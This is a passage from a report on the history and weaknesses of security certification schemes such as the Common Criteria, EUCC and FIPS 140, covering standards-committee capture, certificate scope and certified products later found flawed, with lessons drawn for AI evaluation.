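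A company that sold in both markets now needed two evaluations. Governments began to discuss a joint scheme in the early 1990s, and experts did most of the drafting in 1994 and 1995. Lipner dates the signing of the Common Criteria to 1999. As under ITSEC, vendors paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products at all but the highest levels. The United States approved its first four private laboratories in 2000, according to Hardy, and by 2004 it had eight laboratories and about 50 validated products. The NSA had taken 15 years to complete 76 evaluations, although the newer list included simpler products such as firewalls.

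The Common Criteria also brought back the menu that Schell had rejected, and with it some new terms:

- The target of evaluation is the product, or the part of a product, under test.
- A protection profile sets out the security requirements for a whole type of product, such as firewalls or smartcards.
- A security target does the same for one particular product, and the vendor writes it.
- The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how rigorously the laboratory checks the product. EAL1 needs only functional tests, while EAL7 needs a formally verified design.

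A higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) means a deeper examination of whatever the vendor claimed, not protection against more threats. In 2020, 85 of the 1,472 certified products were at EAL6 or above, and EAL4 was the highest level that commercial products commonly reached.

A protection profile matches threats to objectives. One threat in the catalogue is that an attacker feeds faulty set-up data into a device to undermine its security. A suitable objective is for the device to withstand repeated attempts to do this. Tables in the profile should show that every threat has an objective and every objective has a reason, which makes some gaps easy to spot. But the tables don't help readers find a threat that nobody listed. Anderson cites a 1999 profile for cash dispensers that "has elected not to include any security policy" and missed many problems that were already well known.

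Kash (2007), in *Faulty criteria*, objected that evaluators mainly checked whether products met their design objectives, rather than how well they performed. In an interview for *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University says that a certified product meets the criteria its vendor claimed, within a defined scope. But buyers often take the certificate to mean that the product is secure in general.

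### One certificate, different levels of strictness

The main attraction of the Common Criteria was mutual recognition, under which each member country accepts certificates from the others. By 2014, seventeen countries carried out evaluations and another nine accepted the results.

This works only if the countries are about equally strict, and Anderson says they are not. In his account, Germany is "almost impossibly difficult", the Netherlands is in the middle, and Spain and Hungary let their laboratories be lenient with vendors. An evaluation in Germany may cost three times as much as one in Hungary. He adds that nobody inside the system can say this publicly without causing a diplomatic incident, so the problem goes uncorrected.

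Anderson offers no measurements for this ranking, but the limits that governments place on recognition suggest that they have doubts too. A BAE Systems press release, in Dark Reading's *BAE Systems STOP OS Secure Application Platform Achieves Common Criteria EAL 4+* (2012), describes EAL4+ as the highest level that international agreements recognised. Viou (2026) puts the usual international limit at EAL2. Within Europe it was typically EAL4, with higher levels recognised in a few technical fields such as smartcards. Governments may want to keep the most sensitive evaluations at home whatever they think of foreign laboratories, but a limit of EAL2 suggests that they also don't fully trust those laboratories.

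### The American retreat

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others. By 2005, some national schemes were questioning whether the process worked. According to Lipner, their members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations and supporting design documents had brought no benefit.

In March 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, which had been the central task of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. From then on, American evaluations would test only specified features of an operating system.

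The new approach requires much less judgement. Evaluators under the old system had to decide whether a design as a whole would resist attack, while a tester under the new one might check that the system locks an account after a set number of wrong passwords. Two competent laboratories should agree on the result, but the test doesn't cover an attacker who gets in by another route. NIAP runs the American scheme, and the revision history in its *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) records a "significant revision" in August 2015 and four updates since. Oracle had version 7 of its Linux system certified against this profile and also at EAL1, the lowest level.

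Since 2015, companies have also worked with governments and academics on collaborative protection profiles, which are meant to replace the assurance levels with one agreed profile for each type of product. Anderson thinks vendors outside Europe have captured the process. His example is certified fax machines, which do not encrypt anything and only have to work as people expect a fax machine to.

### Was it worth the effort?

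Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and later led secure software development at Microsoft, concludes that the negatives appear to outweigh the positives. The government was too small a customer to change how vendors built products, and researchers spent years on features that few people used. Anderson is harsher about the Common Criteria. He compares it to a rubber crutch, which can help win over a judge but shouldn't be trusted with serious weight. He estimates that a start-up selling security hardware may need several million euros and several years to get through the process.

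The best argument for the scheme is that it raised basic security. Most major vendors put their operating systems through C2 evaluation, and features such as individual file permissions are now common. Lipner accepts that this case is stronger, but leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. Some probably would have, because the products the draft gave as examples of C1 and C2 were already on sale in 1982.

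International recognition is a clearer gain, at least for vendors, who can use one certificate in many countries. Microsoft, one of the companies that benefit, has called the arrangement "unprecedented security goodness". Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, borrows from Churchill to sum up the findings of the computer scientist Richard Smith, saying that the Common Criteria is the worst evaluation scheme except for all the others that have been tried. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, similarly calls security standards and testing in general "at best a partial success" but still the closest thing to an answer.

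Lipner and Schaefer differ on why so few high-security products appeared. Lipner mainly blames a lack of customers. Schaefer thinks slow and overcautious interpretation drove vendors away, and he still prefers the Orange Book's ordered classes to the Common Criteria's catalogue of selectable requirements. The history of C2 supports Lipner's explanation, because C2 vendors faced the same forum and the same gradual growth in requirements, yet evaluations multiplied once agencies had to buy C2 systems. Schaefer's explanation may still account for part of the shortage at the top, where evaluations were more demanding and a long delay could last for a product's whole commercial life.

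### Europe's current scheme

The European Union has kept the Common Criteria but is replacing the national schemes around them with the EUCC. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes the scheme as voluntary and open to hardware, software and components such as chips. The EUCC regulation sets two certificate levels, "substantial" and "high".

The EUCC scheme went live on 27 February 2025, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, and the French cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates about six weeks later, including one for a Thales card used in the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. EUCC was to replace the older European recognition agreement, SOG-IS, by January 2026. A typical entry in TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) covers an NXP security chip at the "high" level. It lists the laboratory and five software versions, and still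 gives the old grade of EAL4+.

A single scheme should make it harder for countries to run the same test by different rules, but it is not yet known whether the laboratories have become equally strict. ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a talk at the Common Criteria community's September conference, called 2026 the first opportunity to assess the scheme's impact. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the act on which EUCC is based.

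### Rules for drafting

Each requirement needs a worked example that stays in the published text. The Orange Book named only systems that were expected to pass. An example of a system that narrowly failed would have been more useful, because most of the arguments were about borderline products.

People who did not write the criteria should try them out before publication. Two teams can grade the same product separately, and where they disagree, the drafters should first suspect the wording. Many of the thresholds that AI developers use would probably fail this trial. For instance, experts can think they agree on what "substantial help" with making a biological weapon means, then disagree when they apply it to the same test results.

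Questions about the criteria will still come up, so somebody needs the authority to answer them by a fixed deadline. The answers should clarify the text without adding new requirements, which can wait for the next edition. If the date of that edition is set in advance, nobody has to defend known mistakes for years to protect an agreement.

Buyers should also read the draft criteria. Schaefer regrets that nobody asked experienced procurement officers to review the wording. They might have warned him that customers would ask for the top grade even if they didn't need it. The criteria should explain which grade suits which use.

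Some requirements will remain a matter of opinion however carefully drafters word them. In 2014 the United States responded by keeping only the requirements that laboratories could test consistently. This is sensible if the certificate also lists the requirements the drafters removed, because otherwise buyers will assume that somebody has checked them.

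## Writing the standard without letting one interest control it

Clearly worded criteria can still favour the people who wrote them. Many members of standards committees come from the industry whose products the committee covers, so a member may help decide whether a competitor can sell its product. In two American disputes, over boiler parts and electrical conduit, companies used a standards body against a rival's product, and the rivals eventually won in the Supreme Court. Critics have accused antivirus vendors and smartcard makers of something similar, but no court has ruled on those accusations.

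### How a committee agrees on a text

Specialists draft the standards, and many work for companies that pay for their time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the main standards bodies as mostly "industry-led and consensus-driven". To work on a European standard, an expert normally joins a committee at a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN. That committee mirrors the European one and sends delegates to it. Anyone may apply in principle, but a charity has to find the money and staff for years of meetings.

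In ISO's usage, consensus means that no important interest still opposes the text on a substantial point, and that the committee has tried to reconcile the arguments. It does not require unanimity. Members raise many of their objections during drafting. A European draft then goes to public enquiry, when national bodies collect comments for the committee to consider. prEN 18286, a draft on quality management for the EU's AI Act, was at this stage in October 2025, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

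The national bodies then vote, with larger countries getting more votes. *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025) explains that members of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, must adopt the result unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. A company that wins an argument at this level therefore wins it in every member country. Some arguments are settled even earlier, at ISO or the IEC. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, can adopt texts directly from those two bodies.

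If the standard supports an EU law, the European Commission requests it and assesses the finished text. If the text is satisfactory, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can respond by restricting or withdrawing the reference.

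American law looks more at the committee's procedure. In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits, so courts must weigh the effects of their conduct before calling it illegal. To qualify, a body needs openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) argues that balance is particularly important because the other four are of little use without it. For example, if a body has 80 vendors and 20 testers and needs 70 per cent of votes to pass a text, the vendors can pass it even if every tester votes against it.

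### A letter about boiler parts

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by 1982. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, to Hydrolevel, whose cutoff had a time delay.

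The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what McDonnell & Miller did next. One of the company's vice presidents, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. The letter went to ASME under the name of another company executive. ASME's staff followed their usual routine and sent it to the subcommittee chairman, so Hardin answered a letter he had helped draft.

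Because Hardin called his answer "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. It still went out on ASME's stationery with a staff member's signature. Hardin warned that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. The reasoning was poor, because a cutoff mounted high enough on the boiler could stop the fuel in time despite the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

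Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained reluctant to buy. After the Wall Street Journal reported the story in 1974, an internal ASME investigation cleared everyone involved. The investigators never discovered James's part in the original letter. His role became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

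Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. The Supreme Court held ASME liable because the society's officers had appeared to act with its authority, even if they were serving their own interests. The Court reasoned that if a society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its officers were doing.

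### A packed meeting

The second case involved the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments routinely turn into law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and a manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed adding its own product. The association decided such questions by a vote of whoever attended, so the steel companies did not need a friendly chairman.

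One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the country's largest maker of steel conduit, together with other steel companies and sales agents, packed the meeting with new members whose only function was to vote against it. The proposal failed, and the association's board rejected an appeal.

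A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, according to Circuit Judge Lumbard's opinion for the appeals court. Antitrust law triples such awards. The steel company argued that its actions counted as lobbying because governments copy the code into law. Lobbying is legal even when it aims to restrict competition. The Supreme Court disagreed with the company because the association was a private body whose members had commercial reasons to exclude a rival. The company had kept to the letter of the association's rules, but this did not protect it, because following rules is no defence if they do not stop interested members from biasing the result.

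### Antivirus vendors and their testers

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, has more security vendors than testing companies among its members. In May 2018 it adopted a standard under which testers disclose their test plans to vendors in advance. NSS Labs, a testing company and AMTSO member, refused to follow it. In a lawsuit that September, NSS Labs argued that vendors could use the plans to prepare their products for the tests, and that vendors had agreed to boycott testers who kept their plans secret. It cited an email in which a Symantec employee wrote that the company would not deal with testers who ignored the standard.

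AMTSO justified its approach by arguing that opaque or unfair tests waste vendors' money, and that a test is more likely to be fair if both sides discuss the method. NSS Labs' record gives this argument some support. TechTarget reports that, in a separate settlement with the vendor CrowdStrike, NSS Labs apologised and retracted negative test results that it admitted were incomplete. AI evaluators face the same difficulty, because developers who see a test beforehand can spot its mistakes but can also train a model to pass it.

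The Justice Department intervened in June 2019. It took no position on whether there had been a boycott, but urged the court not to assume that AMTSO was balanced enough to qualify for the protection Congress had created. In August the judge dismissed the claims but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. The *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, notes that the standard was voluntary, that members had adopted it in what appeared to be a legitimate vote, and that its foreword gave a plausible reason for it. NSS Labs had not shown how much of the market the defendants controlled, and one of them, ESET, had voted against the standard.

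NSS Labs filed a new complaint, then dropped the case in December 2019 before the judge ruled on it. In a press release, its chief executive said that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure" (NSS Labs, 2019). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied AMTSO's request for legal fees on a procedural point (*NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc*, 2020). The court never decided whether there had been a boycott or whether AMTSO qualified for the protection.

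### A security rule that suits smartcard makers

A company can also hurt its rivals by asking for a stricter standard. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson describes smartcard makers pressing Common Criteria laboratories to apply a requirement called AVA_VAN.5 to all cryptographic products. He says it essentially forces a company to develop its product on computers with no internet connection. This seriously inconveniences ordinary software companies, which rely on online services such as GitHub. Some of these companies make hardware security modules, which protect cryptographic keys and compete with smartcards. Anderson believes the requirement is meant to impose this burden.

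Anderson's best evidence is that smartcard standards require a lot of effort to keep the chip's design secret, for example by shredding waste, while most attackers probed the chip or measured its power use and did not need the design. He adds that isolating computers did not stop the Stuxnet attack on Iran or Edward Snowden's leaks from US intelligence. Still, isolation could stop less capable attackers, and Anderson does not report the smartcard makers' side. The dispute was unresolved when he wrote in 2020.

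The same problem could arise with AI. A large developer might propose requiring expensive protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, knowing that smaller rivals could not afford it. The protection might still be worth having, so a commercial motive alone is not enough reason to reject a requirement.

### Why companies write the rules anyway

Defenders of industry-led committees usually argue that companies have the people who understand the technology. Anderson recalls an interbank committee on security standards where only about four people knew what they were talking about, one of them from IBM. Hennessy and Mügge note in *European standardization in flux* (2026) that standards bodies supply expertise that lawmakers lack, and that a standard is easier to update than a law.

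This is a good argument for letting companies draft standards, particularly in AI, where developers know the most about their own models. It is a weaker argument for letting them control the vote or interpret the text afterwards. The steel companies recruited people to outvote an expert panel. Hardin and James were experts, but ASME could have asked someone else on the subcommittee to answer the letter.

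Balanced voting is meant to keep each group's expertise while limiting any one group's control over the standard. Some American bodies sort members into classes, such as producers, users and general interest, and limit each class's share of the votes. The result depends on who defines the classes and assigns members to them. A consultant may count as independent while working for a producer, and AMTSO could have had equal numbers of vendors and testers without including anyone who buys antivirus software.

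Public money can help groups that cannot afford to take part. The EU helps fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work, although these organisations cannot vote in CEN's ballots. A funded expert can explain a problem that companies would rather ignore, but a few experts cannot follow every working group.

Appeals did little in the American cases. The fire association's board let the packed vote stand, and James still led the subcommittee that considered Hydrolevel's complaint. An appeal is more useful if the people who hear it have no connection to the committee or the affected companies.

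Antitrust law provides a check from outside the committee, but it works slowly. The Supreme Court's decision came eleven years after Hardin's letter, and the ruling on the packed meeting came eight years after the meeting. Lawsuits can also discourage legitimate standards work. Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, written by the law firm that defended AMTSO, points out that standards bodies tend to have small budgets and volunteer directors. A bigger limitation for AI is that antitrust law protects competition. A rival shut out by an unfair rule can sue, but if developers agree on a dangerously easy test, there may be no injured competitor to sue.

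### Who sits on Europe's AI committee

JTC 21 draws its members largely from industry, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which cites earlier work by Kilian and colleagues. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack resources or do not know that they can. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* raises the concern that the resulting standards will favour large companies over citizens and small businesses. This imbalance is evidence that industry could capture the process, but neither work shows that industry members have weakened a particular requirement.

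It is hard to find out whom the experts work for. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission for their affiliations and one working group's minutes. The Commission's digital department replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the experts' affiliations made public and consultants to disclose their clients.

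In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission emphasises its own supervision. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they attend meetings and advise on the law but do not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. CEN and CENELEC also have to report every six months on how they have helped small businesses and social groups take part.

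Hennessy and Mügge, drawing on policy documents and ten interviews, describe a more active role for the Commission. They found that it had, by its own admission, intervened in exceptional ways, joining working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Its officials probably have more influence than their lack of a vote suggests, because the Commission will later decide whether to accept the text. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interventions could damage the legitimacy of European standards.

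This supervision may not catch a lenient test. The Commission checks whether a standard meets the law's requirements, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content beyond that. If the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, the Commission might find it hard to reject a low pass mark.

JTC 21's standards for the AI Act cover high-risk systems. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models rely on a separate code of practice, which industry has also had a large part in shaping, according to *Regulating AI Agents*.

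### Signs of capture that an outsider can check

To check whether one interest controls a committee, an outsider can look for a list of members and their employers and, if the committee publishes one, count votes by type of member. A text that passed with 80 per cent support is suspect if nearly all the opposition came from testers or users. A sudden rise in membership just before a vote is another warning sign, particularly if the new members have never commented on a draft.

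Official interpretations deserve as much attention as the standard, because a short letter can exclude a product without any vote. Each published interpretation should name who asked the question, who answered it, and their employers. ASME's investigators could have uncovered the problem by asking who drafted the original letter.

Reviewers can compare the standard with public records of accidents and attacks to look for signs that one interest controlled it. If an expensive requirement would have prevented few of them, it may be there to burden a competitor, and it helps to check which companies already met it when the committee proposed it. Another sign is a well-known failure that the standard leaves out. Anderson says that vendors write Common Criteria profiles around what they can do easily, sometimes covering the code that starts a device but leaving out most of its operating system.

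Calling a standard voluntary is weak evidence that companies are free to ignore it. Schwabe advises standards bodies to state in their documents that a standard is voluntary and to explain how it helps competition. That is sensible legal advice for any committee, including one controlled by one interest. Contracts and licence terms are better evidence. A tester may have little choice but to follow the standard if the largest vendors refuse to work with testers that don't, or forbid customers to let anyone run comparative tests.

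## Deciding exactly what the certificate covers

A certificate may apply to only part of what a buyer is purchasing, so buyers can misread it even when a fair committee wrote a clear standard. Somebody has to decide which version the tester will examine and under what conditions. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that in a Common Criteria evaluation, the vendor makes much of that decision through its security target, which defines the scope.

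### A product, a process or an organisation

A company that sells a phone-controlled door lock could seek a certificate for the lock, for how the company writes software, or for how it manages security across the business.

| Subject of the certificate | What a buyer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Product: version 4.2 of the lock | A tester examined this version and found that it met the listed requirements | Whether version 4.3 meets them, and how the lock performs on anything not listed |
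| Process: how the company writes and reviews software | Staff followed a defined method when the auditor looked | Whether the method caught the flaws in this lock |
| Management system: how the company handles security risks | The company identifies its risks and makes someone responsible for them | How secure any of its locks are |

The product certificate is the most useful for choosing a lock, but the next software update may put it out of date. A management-system certificate can outlast many updates because it depends little on any of them. Some schemes mix the approaches. The Common Criteria lead to product certificates, but *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes their main focus as the development process, on the assumption that a sound process will usually produce a secure product.

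AI developers face the same choice. A company that updates its model every few weeks will probably prefer a certificate for its testing process, because the certificate would stay valid after an update. A buyer who wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs results from testing that model with the safeguards the company uses.

### Secure hardware running vulnerable software

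Banks store cryptographic keys and check customers' PINs in hardware security modules. In 1994 NIST launched FIPS 140, a scheme for assessing how well such devices resist tampering. The IBM 4758 was the first module to reach level 4, the highest. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes its defences as layers of conductive mesh inside a hard compound that is difficult to tell apart from the mesh, all within a metal case.

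A mesh cannot protect against a badly designed command. The module runs an application that answers requests from the bank's computers, and an attacker who can send requests may find a combination of them whose answers reveal a key or a PIN. Academic researchers found such flaws by studying the commands, without opening the case. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson says that bank standards bodies require some weak algorithms and vulnerable commands so that new modules work with old systems.

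NIST validates some cryptographic software under FIPS 140, so Anderson simplifies a little in describing the scheme as covering a device's hardware but not its software. Even so, a bank that relied on the certificate would have had little assurance about the application.

European rules on electronic signatures left a similar gap. A certified smartcard can keep a signing key secret, but it has no screen, so it signs whatever the computer sends, including a document substituted by a virus. Anderson says the schemes exclude this problem because it is too hard to solve.

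### Terminals that were "evaluated" but not "certified"

Drimer and his Cambridge colleagues tested two of the most widely used card terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, which gave manufacturers several ways to meet its requirement on tampering. For example, a terminal qualified if planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000.

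The researchers tapped the data line between card and terminal, using a bent paperclip in the Ingenico and a needle through a drilled hole in the Dione. With practice, this took minutes. The PIN crossed this line unencrypted because British banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not encrypt it, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. The line also carried a copy of the card's magnetic strip, so a thief could make a fake card and withdraw cash wherever machines still accepted strips. The researchers repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC.

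Resistance to taps was one of the requirements. The Ingenico terminal had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile from APACS, the banks' trade association, and that profile required protection against PIN taps too. These were therefore false passes rather than gaps in coverage. The laboratories may have had an impossible task, because Drimer and colleagues doubted that any small, cheap terminal could meet the requirement. They had designed, but not built, a thin circuit that would sit inside the card slot and bypass all the tamper protection.

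GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain, told the researchers that the terminal was only "evaluated", not "certified". A government body reviews the tests of a certified product, and the report must be public. APACS itself had approved this terminal, using a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated", though few shopkeepers could have known how it differed from "certified".

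APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in use. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that few terminals had been compromised. APACS may have been right about what criminals preferred, but that would not show that the terminals met the requirement.

### Two flaws in Infineon's chips

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and computers. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia announced a flaw called ROCA in the way many of these chips created RSA keys. An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out which two large prime numbers produced its public half. Finding random primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime, which gave the primes a recognisable structure. The researchers showed that an attacker could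 use this structure to work out the primes from the public key alone.

Reuters' *Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers* (2017) put the worst-case cost of breaking a key at $76 for 1024 bits and about $40,000 for 2048 bits. The longer key could take one processor core about 140 years to break, according to cr.yp.to (2017), but attackers can rent many cores at once. The flaw affected only how keys were created. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, advised that users could create an RSA key with other software and use it safely on the same device.

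Devices with the flaw had held FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates since at least 2012, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified the function as part of a software library, and that the process revealed no mathematical weakness. It is unclear how thoroughly anyone checked for one. Anderson says the Common Criteria explicitly exclude cryptography, so evaluators may have certified the library without assessing the mathematics behind the shortcut.

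The certificates were also little help in identifying who was at risk. In June 2017 an Austrian health-service provider sent EU governments a memo naming two vulnerable card products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same Infineon library, and its government did not learn of the problem until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues later traced references between certificates, starting from the two products in the memo. They reached more than 100 certificates but did not find Estonia's until they started from every chip that contained the same version of the library.

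The second flaw, EUCLEAK, affected a different kind of key. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found that when Infineon's chips signed a message, one step took longer for some secret numbers than for others. An attacker who opens the device and records the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes can later calculate the signing key. Roche, who works for the French security company NinjaLab, demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device people use to log in to online accounts.

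He began with a cheap smartcard containing a similar chip, because it let him run his own programs with keys he already knew. The project took two years, with long breaks. His basic equipment cost about €10,000, and he also used a €30,000 oscilloscope that he thinks he could have done without. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes later work by staff at the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

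The vulnerable code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. Evaluators tested most of the chips at AVA_VAN.5, the strictest grade of vulnerability assessment. EUCLEAK looks more like a false pass than a coverage gap. Evaluators have access to the source code, and Infineon had included a defence against this kind of attack. It disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random one, but the random number was too small. The evaluators may have missed this because, as far as Roche knows, nobody had shown such an attack on this algorithm before.

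A product can still be worth using even if its certificate is wrong. NinjaLab advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys rather than go without, because the main danger to online accounts is phishing and the EUCLEAK attack requires physical access to the device.

### Matching certificates to known flaws

In a 2023 study, Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products turn out to have flaws. Their software downloaded the public documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, extracted each product's name, maker and version, and looked for matches in the US National Vulnerability Database. They checked the matches for a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 per cent were correct.

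They found known vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, or about 7 per cent. The real share is probably much higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and smartcard makers rarely report flaws there. About 41 per cent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of those products may have included fixes, but the documents often omit this information.

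Stricter testing was associated with less severe vulnerabilities. For six of the nine requirements the researchers examined, the correlation with average severity was between −0.24 and −0.35. The correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was very weak. These results give some support to deeper testing, although companies that pay for it may already build better products.

The study counts a flaw anywhere in a product, even in a part that the certificate excludes, because the documents describe the boundaries too vaguely for software to read. The researchers argue that this matches what users expect. But some vendors rely on the boundary. Several certificate updates dismissed known vulnerabilities as out of scope and left the reasons in a confidential report. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect to its local network, so the laboratory probably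 never tested its network connection.

*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the product. This can be reasonable if the faulty part cannot be updated, but a customer who relies on that part is no safer.

The 2024 study mainly examined how certified products depend on each other. The researchers collected 2,712 references between 5,394 products, labelled 400 of them by hand, and trained a model to label the rest with about 90 per cent accuracy. About 62 per cent of smartcards reused something from another certified product, and about a dozen chips supported more than 10 per cent of all certified products. An Infineon chip containing the ROCA flaw had the most products depending on it, with 77. Many companies similarly build AI products on a few developers' models,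 so one mistaken certificate for a widely used model could undermine the certificates of many applications.

### Reading an ISO/IEC 27001 scope statement

A company seeking an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate chooses the boundaries of its management system. It has to consider how the parts inside those boundaries depend on the parts outside, but it can certify a single department or site.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a service that uses AI to turn recorded consultations into written notes. The supplier's certificate covers "hosting and support of the ClearNote platform from the Leeds office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3". The hospital can check each part of this sentence:

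- **"Hosting and support"** does not mention software development, so the auditor may never have looked at how the company writes and tests its code.
- **"The ClearNote platform"** may not include a separate research system where the company keeps recordings to train its next model.
- **"From the Leeds office"** leaves out a team in another city, even if its engineers can open patients' recordings.
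- **"Statement of applicability version 3"** refers to the list of controls the company chose. The hospital should ask for this list and for the reasons the company gives for leaving any out.

The hospital should then ask the supplier to trace one recording from the microphone to its deletion, naming every system and office that handles it. If a copy goes to the research system, the certificate does not cover that copy, however careful the auditor was. Even if every system is in scope, the hospital would need separate evidence that the notes are accurate or that the software resists attack.

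### The case for a narrow scope

Vendors sometimes narrow the scope to hide a weakness, but testers also have good reasons to want it narrow. Two laboratories can expect the same result only if they test the same version with the same settings against the same kinds of attack. No laboratory could finish testing a product for every possible use. Roche adds that security chips are designed to do very little, which leaves attackers fewer ways in and makes the chips easier to audit.

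However, a set of narrow tests can miss flaws in how the parts fit together. An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the requirements for individual parts of a similar terminal met or exceeded best practice, but that designers had no guidance on how their part fitted into the whole. The core specifications for card payments were 726 pages long, and no single document explained how the options affected security. The researchers proposed a short document setting out the threats and which part of the system deals with each, to be made public if the public has to rely on the system. That would let laboratories keep their tests narrow while still taking account of how the parts connect.

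A narrow scope also does little to make a test repeatable if its details are secret. Janovsky and colleagues point out that evaluation laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential, so nobody else can repeat the work.

A laboratory could run a fixed set of questions on one version of an AI model and expect similar results each time. But customers may retrain the model or connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and the same questions would reveal little about how it behaves after those changes. The certificate should list which of these changes the laboratory tested.

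### A checklist for scope

Those who run the scheme should settle these points before testing starts:

- Ask several buyers what decision they will base on the certificate, and choose a product, process or management-system certificate to suit.
- Identify the exact version and settings, along with the version of every shared component. For an AI application, this includes the underlying model and its safeguards.
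- List the assumptions about users and attackers, and reject any that ordinary customers cannot meet, such as a network that no attacker can reach.
- Trace whatever needs protection through the whole system. Wherever it leaves the tested part, name who is responsible for it.
- If a vendor narrows the scope after someone finds a flaw, publish the change and the reason.

The certificate itself should then state its limits:

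- Put the main exclusions on the first page, in words that a buyer without technical training can follow.
- Name the laboratory and the body that reviewed its work, and do not let vendors use "evaluated" to suggest a review that never happened.
- Give the date of the tests, and publish enough of the method for another laboratory to repeat them.
- Describe what the laboratory left out as plainly as what it tested. For an AI model, the text might read: "We tested version 3.1 through the company's online service with its safety filters on. We did not test it with the filters off, after retraining by customers, or when connected to other software."

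## Approving the testers and having enough of them

A clear scope does not help much if the tester misses faults. The card terminals that leaked PINs through a paperclip had passed a laboratory's tests. Accreditors try to identify in advance which laboratories are likely to miss faults. Their decisions also affect how long applicants wait for a certificate. Governments have postponed deadlines for outside assessment of American defence contractors and European medical device makers, partly because there were too few approved assessors.

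### How an accreditor approves a laboratory

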